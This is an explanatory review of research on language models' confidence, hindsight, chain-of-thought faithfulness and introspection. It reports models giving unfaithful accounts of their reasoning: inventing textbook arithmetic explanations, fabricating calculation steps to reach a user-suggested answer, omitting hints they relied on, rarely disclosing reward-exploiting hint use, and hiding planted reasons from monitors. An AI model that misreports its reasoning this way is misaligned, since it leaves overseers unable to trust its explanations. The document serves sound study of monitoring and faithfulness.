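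But answering questions doesn't always help a model judge its performance better. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reports a Carnegie Mellon experiment with trivia, sports predictions and a picture-guessing game, in which four chatbots failed to adjust their confidence after performing poorly, while people adjusted theirs. Both results can be true, because a model may get better at ranking its own answers while still overestimating its total score.

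### What the activations add

Kale also trained linear probes on the open models' activations to predict whether an answer was right. The best probes had a higher AUROC than the models' stated confidence, by 0.05 to 0.11 before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. They also reduced calibration error by 0.17 to 0.20 for facts and logic, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for mathematics.

Some of the improvement in calibration may have little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. The probes were trained on about a thousand examples with known results, so they could learn how often the model was right overall. Giving that figure as the confidence for every question would produce a calibration error near zero. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge, because a constant forecast scores 0.5. But a probe could still raise AUROC by learning which kinds of question are hard, which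 an outside observer could also learn.

Waiting for the answer costs time and computing power. Asking for confidence afterwards took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation in Kale's tests, so Kale looked for a way to predict the later confidence earlier:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and record its activations when it is asked for confidence before and after each answer.
2. Train a "teacher" probe on the later activations to predict whether each answer is right. For one question, it might give a probability of 0.83.
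3. Train another predictor to estimate that 0.83 from the earlier activations, by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the teacher's.
4. For a new question, use only the earlier activations and the trained predictor.

The teacher's value of 0.83 is more informative than the label "right" because it distinguishes an answer that was likely to be right from one that was right by luck. The table shows average AUROC for the open models.

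| Domain | Probe before the answer | Predictor trained on the teacher | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the method closed between half and three quarters of the gap. It also worked on new sets of questions from the same domain, but not reliably across domains, so a predictor trained on trivia may not work for mathematics.

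Kale designed the method to save computation, but it could also help with hindsight. The predictor doesn't need an answer to a new question, so a tester could apply it to a fresh copy of the model that has read only "How many teeth does an alligator have?" The number 76 could not influence the result, and the tester would not have to ask the model to imagine that it had never seen that number.

### Related words and the feeling of knowing

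People seem to infer a feeling of knowing from indirect clues. According to the psychologist Asher Koriat, this feeling grows with the amount and intensity of the information that comes to mind. Reder and Ritter argued in 1992 that the initial feeling of knowing depends on familiarity with the terms of the question, not with the answer. On either account, mentioning related things could make people feel that they know an answer when they don't.

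Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge whether it could answer a question. They asked the model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, excluding any text that contained the correct answer.

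| Text before the question | Feeling of knowing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 0.397 |

The model was already overconfident when given the question alone, and related words hardly made this worse. They raised the feeling of knowing by 0.075 and accuracy by 0.070. The feeling of knowing was 0.490 higher with related words than with unrelated ones, while accuracy was only 0.054 higher. Most of the gap in the feeling of knowing comes from the unrelated words, which sharply lowered it without reducing accuracy.

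Incorrect sentences on the right topic raised the model's feeling of knowing, its confidence that it could answer, by 0.173. This was a larger increase than any other text produced, but accuracy fell slightly.

A disclosed answer is also related text, so it may raise the feeling of knowing in the same way. The model answered 47.8 percent of the questions correctly with related words in the context and 40.8 percent without them, so it had reason to be more confident when the words were present. But a model that reported this higher confidence as its earlier confidence would show a hindsight shift, even if it had correctly judged how much the words improved its present ability.

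The experiment doesn't show how large this shift would be for a disclosed answer, because Fu and colleagues excluded texts with the correct answer. A tester could measure it by asking the same yes-or-no question after disclosing a true answer, a false one or none. The test should also include ordinary models, because Fu and colleagues ran this comparison on one specially trained model and acknowledge that its training may have made it sensitive to such cues.

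Another result suggests that when an answer comes up readily, the model's feeling of knowing rises even if the answer is wrong. The test used 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The feeling of knowing averaged 0.413 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.808 when the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time, although only 31 questions fell into the second group. A number that the user has just mentioned comes up very readily, so it may also raise the feeling of knowing.

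Learning answers in training causes a different problem. When Fu and colleagues taught seven ordinary models new facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the feeling of knowing fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. After an update, a model may therefore misjudge even what it knows now, apart from any difficulty in reporting what it knew earlier.

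### More confidence in one's own answer

A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. People tend to attribute good qualities to options they have chosen, which *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) calls *choice-supportive bias*.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, looked for this bias by asking Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice from an imaginary second model and made a final choice. In half of the conditions, it could see its first answer, and in the others, the answer was replaced with "xx". The researchers had already calculated its initial confidence from its token probabilities, and this confidence never appeared in the conversation.

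The final choice differed from the first in 13.1 percent of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. This comparison overstates the bias, because a model that can't see its first answer may pick a different one by chance. The change in confidence is clearer evidence. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

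Copying doesn't explain the result. In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched answers in 74.5 percent of those cases, compared with 8.8 percent when it saw its real answer. When the researchers attributed the first answer in the latitude task to another model, the bias nearly vanished. Gemma's final choice differed from that answer in 33.2 percent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden.

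Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar effect by moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's. They asked six open models to rate their confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on how confidence was measured. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

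The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Only one option could be right, so a consistent model's confidence in the four should have totaled 100 percent. The total averaged between 198 and 315 percent when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135 and 243 percent when they came from the user. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the text may not explain the whole difference.

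Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This improved calibration in their tests, but three of every four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's estimates would have helped. Better calibration doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

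A model's retrospective confidence can be inflated before anyone tells it the correct answer, because reading its own reply can make it more confident. Suppose a model is 60 percent sure of an answer as it gives it, but says it is 80 percent sure after reading its reply. If a tester first asks for its confidence at that point, the recorded figure will be 20 points higher than the model's confidence when it answered.

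### Tests that need no spoken report

Researchers can give a model a decision that depends on its confidence instead of asking it to state that confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Delegate Game, adapted from research on animals. The model first sees how often a teammate answers correctly, then chooses whether to answer each question itself or pass it to the teammate. Its goal is to get the team as many correct answers as possible. A model that knows which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

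Ackerman compared the decisions with the models' answers in an earlier test that had no teammate, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length. Many models kept more of the questions they had answered correctly, but the remaining correlation was never above about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When he used the spread of the models' answer probabilities instead of correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

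Visible signs of difficulty, including a model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer, often predicted the decisions at least as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may have improved further.

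Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to testing reconstruction. The model sees a question from the earlier test without the answer it gave, reads that this answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it needs to work out what it would have said. Ackerman subtracted the changes in answers that occurred when the model read only that its response had been "lost in transmission".

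Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, random guessing, implausible answers or added noise could not explain the increase on either set of multiple-choice questions. This is some evidence that a model can reconstruct its earlier answer and use it, although the game doesn't require the model to say what that answer was.

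In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent.

The researchers then altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when they pushed the activations toward low confidence, and on 7.0 percent when they pushed them toward high confidence. These pushes may have changed more than confidence. The researchers had found the direction of the push by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions on which its preference was weak, so the push may have acted partly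 on the preference for abstaining.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did. But for all four models tested, it improved predictions of whether the model would abstain, a use that calibration scores don't measure. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer. If so, "I was 90 percent sure" may describe the model's readiness to answer better than its chance of being right.

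### When to ask

The abstention experiments also show that a later instruction can contaminate a measurement of confidence. In their final phase, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, such as 60 percent, and varied the threshold. Confidence measured before the model received this rule, together with the rule itself, predicted its decisions. The rule had already affected the token probabilities measured afterwards, so they largely reflected the resulting decision. A tester could not have recovered the earlier confidence from them alone.

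A disclosed answer could have the same effect, as the experiments with related text suggest. The tester should therefore measure the feeling of knowing in a conversation that contains the question and no hints about the answer. To measure retrospective confidence, the tester should let the model answer in another conversation and ask how confident it is before revealing whether it was right. Confidence stated later can be better, because a model's own work can be informative. When Fu and colleagues showed their trained model more of its reasoning on 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC of its feeling of knowing rose from 0.60 to 0.91.

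To check whether the model becomes more confident when it sees its own answer, the tester can also have a fresh copy judge the answer as if someone else had given it. The tester should record all the estimates outside the conversation, along with the exact prompt and the model version. After revealing the correct answer, the tester can compare the model's report of its earlier confidence with this record.

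If the user has already revealed the answer, a fresh copy of the model can still give a feeling-of-knowing judgment when shown only the question. But only a record made at the time can show how confident the model was on that occasion.

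## Explanations given once the answer is known

A model's reasons are harder to check than its confidence, because an explanation can be detailed and sensible without describing how the model reached its answer. A *faithful explanation* names the factors that caused the answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often called a *chain of thought*, can affect the answer because the model reads it when answering, while an explanation written afterwards can't. Reasoning written first is more misleading than a later explanation when a hint in the prompt has already settled the answer. It reads like a derivation, although the model would have reached the same answer whatever it wrote.

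### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a false explanation written after the answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which of its *features*, patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts, contributed to the reply. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

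Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who asks how 36 + 59 makes 95 may want to learn the method, and the reply would help them. The reply is wrong only as an account of what the model did, like the reasons that Shkolnikov's models gave for secret choices they had not made.

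### The hint method

Anthropic could check the explanation because it could trace the model's computation. The most common alternative only requires changing the prompt. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checked whether the answer changed. They found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

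Young's version of the hint method has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again in a new conversation with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model changes its answer to B.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

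If the answer switches to B on 120 questions and the reasoning acknowledges the hint on 48 of them, the rate is 48/120, or 40 percent. Step 1 is the baseline, like a foresight estimate.

A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answered correctly. The questions are also open-ended, so the model can't pick the hinted answer from a short list.

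### How often models acknowledge a hint

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

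Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size.

Young also used a procedure that accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords and had three other models judge the rest. The table shows the percentage of cases that each procedure counted as acknowledging the hint.

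| What the hint claimed | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 88.4 | 79.4 |

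Much of the difference in the second row probably comes from what each procedure counts. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A response that mentions the professor but presents an argument for B as decisive would count in the keyword search but might not count for the judge.

The first row is the most relevant to what a model used to think, because its hint is a false statement about the model's own earlier answer. Sonnet 4 found that the models acknowledged relying on this hint in only about a third of cases. Wu's models often corrected such statements, but their real answer was still in the conversation, whereas Young's models had no record to check.

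DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and the judges may have applied different standards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found evidence for the last explanation when it repeated the test in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to be much more faithful than the 2025 paper reported, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts and came close to the published figure. Without an independent way to tell which judge is right, rates from different studies are hard to compare.

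### Correct hints and current models

Anthropic had reported that several newer models rarely followed such hints, which would make the test uninformative. Redwood tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, and all of them still followed some incorrect hints. The newest GPT models followed these hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them.

Redwood could see only a summary of these GPT models' reasoning, as with the newest Claude models. The summary may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the researcher who designed them was about 85 percent confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

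All 30 models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This gap might be misleading because a model given a correct hint can mention it and also give a valid argument, in which case a judge may not be able to tell whether the model relied on the hint. When Redwood counted every mention of the hint, the median gap fell to 21 points.

A model may also find the correct answer on its own when asked a second time. Claude Opus 4.1 corrected about 31 percent of its earlier mistakes without any hint. When Redwood dropped every question a model solved without the hint in any of five attempts, the gap fell to 19 points. Making both adjustments together might reduce the gap further.

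Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent.

This difference matters for hindsight because a user who reveals an answer usually reveals the correct one. If a user mentions that an alligator has 76 teeth and asks the model to work out the number, the model may give good reasons for 76 without saying that the user supplied it. The reasons would contain no errors from which a reader could tell that the model had worked towards a known answer.

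### Clues that the user did not state

Hints can also reach a model through documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's message or a software tool's output also contained evidence of the user's preferences, either as a summary or as raw material such as emails.

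When an answer matched the preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning included a stated intention to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when it was given a summary, and less common when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

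Answers matched the preference only 43 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the condition, so some may have matched by chance. In those cases, the model was not tailoring its answer and had nothing to disclose. If preferences from tools influenced fewer answers, a larger share of the matches would be due to chance, which would widen the gap.

Instructing the models to name the source of all relevant information reduced the difference between the two channels in only seven models. In some of them, this was mostly because they disclosed less when the preference came from the user. GPT-5.6 Luna, used as a monitor, detected answers that followed a preference with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.73. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised its AUROC by at most 0.019, so the reasoning gave this monitor little useful information beyond the rest of the transcript.

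### Omission and concealment

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint method may count an explanation as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A model performs many computations in parallel, and no readable text could list them all. Training models to mention hints could therefore teach them to pass the test without making their explanations more informative about other factors.

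An omission need not be deceptive, as the objection says. But the hint method selects cases in which the answer changed when the hint was added, so the hint made the difference, except where the answer switched by chance. An explanation that leaves out the hint will mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose B, even if every sentence in it is true.

Young compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they may just be giving short answers that leave out most of the reasoning. Showing suppression would require evidence that models omit hints more often than equally important steps. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only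 the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a reason in the model's private reasoning. In one version, the reason to avoid mentioning Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In another, it was hatred of humans. The paper reports that the planted reasoning shaped the models' outputs, but the models wouldn't disclose this. Unlike the two paths in Claude's addition, these reasons were written down where the model could read them. A model may therefore fail to report a cause even when reporting it takes no insight into its own activations.

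### Reasoning towards a settled answer

Anthropic also observed Claude working backwards from a hint. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate, it sometimes described doing a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they also suggested a final answer, it sometimes chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. For example, if the task is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user suggests 4, a model working backwards can divide 4 by 5 and report 0.8 as the cosine it calculated. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match.

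On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step that the model described, the square root of 64. The contrast suggests that the same model can write both faithful and invented reasoning in much the same style. But Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, so a calculation may have happened even if the method didn't find it. Analysing even a short prompt also took hours of human work, which limits how many explanations can be checked this way.

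Cox and colleagues used probes to show that models can settle on an answer early without a hint. In further tests, they replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed no more than 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A model can thus reach an answer without written reasoning and still abandon it when given reasoning that supports a different one.

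When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' activations toward the wrong answer, the models often generated reasoning to support it, much as a person might defend a choice they never made. In one case, the reasoning included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

However, the push on the activations continued while the models wrote their reasoning, so it may have produced the false premises directly. Pushing only the activations before the reasoning would test whether an early leaning toward an answer is enough to produce them. The push changed few answers in a model trained to reason at length, so the results from small ordinary models may not apply to reasoning models.

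Boppana and colleagues used a probe to stop the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B early. This cut up to 80 percent of the tokens on a general knowledge test with similar accuracy, but only up to 30 percent on difficult science questions. Passages in which a model backtracked or announced a sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change, so these passages usually reflected real thinking.

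### Explaining a mistake after the reveal

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models read three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and give their confidence and a brief reason for each match. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its original matches.

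The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions without background information about the texts. Guessing would be 33 percent accurate. The last column counts explanations that contained "stereotyping" or a related word, and it also includes sessions with other prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
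| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical model, but also the least accurate and most confident. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't indicate the quality of its judgment, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of what produced the judgment.

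The conclusion about accuracy depends mainly on DeepSeek V4. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones tended to mention stereotyping more often. The count also includes uses of the word that don't criticise the model's own reasoning. The study uses only three texts.

A model that judges poorly can still diagnose its mistakes correctly. DeepSeek V4 assigned the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 90 percent of the sessions without background information, so stereotyping is a plausible explanation. A tester could check this by rewriting the answer in a casual style and seeing whether fresh copies of the model then assign it to the teenager.

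Lee tested whether a warning in advance would help. A one-sentence reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63 to 84 percent but did not detectably change DeepSeek V4's. Being able to name a mistake after seeing the answer evidently didn't mean that a model could avoid it when given a relevant reminder beforehand.

The same sessions could be used to test hindsight more closely. Each model gave a reason for every match before the reveal, so a tester could compare those reasons with the model's later explanations. If a model first cited "emotional maturity" and later claimed to have relied on formal wording, its stated reasons would have changed after it learned the truth, as the relevance ratings of Fischhoff's students did.

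### When the model needs the written steps

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is a good reply to the results from hint tests. It argues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring without containing every factor behind a decision. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the reasoning more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a story about how it thinks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results are likely to be part of the computation.

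Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models by making some hints hard to use. In 2026, Dhoot repeated the test on eleven models from six families. A simple hint gave the wrong answer directly. A complex hint required a calculation. For example, it could give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

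With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was at most 5 points. When the models used a complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation, so a reader could see what they were doing.

Dhoot notes that the models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to follow them. A separate test measured how much written reasoning helped each model decode different hints. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A stronger model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning on a problem where a weaker one does.

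Even where models could decode a hint silently, they concealed its use in less than 30 percent of cases. Dhoot thinks they may have learned this openness in training, in which case different training could remove it. The test also depended on people being able to read the reasoning, but a model might need written steps and still write them in a form that nobody else understands.

Claude's invented cosine shows another limit. A model may need written steps to solve a problem but be unable to carry them out, and it may then make up steps that lead to a suggested answer. The reply is strongest for problems that a model reliably solves with written reasoning but fails to solve without it.

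Once a model has seen the answer, its written reasoning may no longer show how it would have reached that answer. A model that has to multiply 4,657 by 3,286 may need to write out the intermediate products, but not if the user has already supplied the result. It can then write a correct multiplication that played no part in producing the answer. A question such as how many teeth an alligator has may not involve any calculation to write down. A tester who wants to know how a model would have reached an answer should therefore collect the reasoning from a fresh copy that hasn't seen the answer, and use problems that the model can't solve without written steps.

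## Whether a report can draw on an earlier internal state

A fresh copy of a model can show how the model usually answers, but not what state it was in on a particular occasion. The activations from that occasion stay in the key-value cache, so a later report could in principle draw on them. To test whether reports do, researchers change the earlier activations while keeping the text the same, and check whether the report changes.

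### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge that it doesn't have |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because it learned to say so in training |
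| Internality | The state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written | A model infers that someone has manipulated it by reading its own strange replies |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state of its own before putting it into words | Researchers stimulate the concept of love, and a model that has begun "I am thinking about" ends with "love" because that word is now the likeliest |

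Suppose a model is told that an alligator has 76 teeth and then says it had been leaning toward 80. The report is accurate if the model's activations favoured 80 before it was told the answer, and grounded if the model would have reported 70 had those activations favoured 70. It fails on internality if the model copied the 80 from an earlier reply. The fourth criterion requires the model to have represented 80 as its own earlier leaning; it is not enough that 80 was an easy number for it to produce. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this fourth criterion.

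Comșa and Shanahan's definition covers only the first two criteria. A model could satisfy it by reading its own transcript, which anyone else could read equally well.

### Claiming a word that someone else wrote

Lindsey's prefill experiment comes closest to testing memory for an earlier state. Each Claude model read a sentence, such as "The coffee shop was bustling with morning customers", and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's turn and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied that it was an accident.

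The models could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response to it. Or they could have compared "bread" with the output they had been about to produce, using activations from before the word appeared.

Lindsey separated these possibilities with *concept injection*, which adds an activation pattern for a known concept to a model's internal state. To get the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. If *h* is the model's state at some layer, *v* the pattern and α the strength of the injection, the new state is

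*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Lindsey injected the pattern while the model was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared. The text didn't change, so a model that relied only on the text should still have denied intending to write "bread". With the injection, the models more often answered that they had intended it. Claude Opus 4.1 even made up a reason for having thought of bread.

The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentence and word, several injection strengths, and layers throughout each of nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Lindsey also ran three controls:

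- Injecting the pattern for a random other word reduced disavowals less than injecting the matching one, so a disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.
- Injecting the matching pattern after the prefill, while the model read the question, had no similar effect.
- The models had to copy out the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten it. In a related experiment with the same kind of injection, all of them could both copy the sentence and name the injected concept well above chance.

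The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Many other models showed a smaller effect, but Lindsey reports each model's best combination of injection layer and strength, so some of the small effects may be due to chance. In Opus 4.1, the effect peaked slightly past the middle layer. Injections two thirds of the way through the model worked best in two of Lindsey's other experiments but were not effective here, so different kinds of self-report probably rely on different mechanisms.

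The question in this experiment is about the past, and the answer depends on activations from before the word appeared. This is good evidence that a model can use an earlier state when it reports on an earlier moment. The evidence that this state was an intention is weaker, because the injection may only have made the coffee shop sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response to it.

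Lindsey suggests that the model runs a consistency check, in which attention compares the word that appeared with the word the model had predicted. Such a check could detect that 76 didn't fit the model's earlier leaning without revealing that the leaning was toward 80. The report "I wouldn't have said that" may therefore be better supported than "I would have said 80".

The experiment also shows that someone can make such a report false by changing the earlier state. Lindsey wrote the word "bread", but after the injection the model reported choosing it. The report was still based on the earlier state, which Lindsey had altered. A user can't do this by revealing an answer later, because new text leaves earlier activations unchanged. But if the user mentions 76 before asking for a guess, that changes the state in which the model guesses, and the model might then report the suggested number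 as its own idea.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey's best-known result is about a model's present state. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection continued while the model replied. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injected concept and named it correctly about 20 percent of the time. None of the released models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

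A general increase in "yes" answers doesn't explain this, because the same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to agree that, for example, humans can breathe underwater. But the model usually failed to detect the injection. When Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey ran these experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20 percent figure may not hold for current models.

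In *Latent Introspection*, researchers injected one of nine concepts into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They turned the injection off before asking the model about it, so the only trace of the concept was in the cache.

When the model received no further information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the first message also included a document on how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Injecting random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

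The model also had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list. The researchers read its choice two layers before the end, where the signal was strongest. With the best prompt, it picked "programming" 99.9 percent of the time when that was the injected concept, and "death" 89 percent of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. On average, its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information, roughly the same as narrowing nine concepts down to three.

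The results depended heavily on the prompt. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked without an explanatory document, and worked best after a long stretch of meaningless filler. The document helped the two Qwen models tested but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 percent. Injections also shifted answers to some unrelated questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The 39.9 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often models would report an earlier state in ordinary use.

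### Why models deny what their activations show

The researchers also used the *logit lens*, a method that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100 percent about four layers before the end, then fell sharply. The model replied "no" even though its activations distinguished injections from controls.

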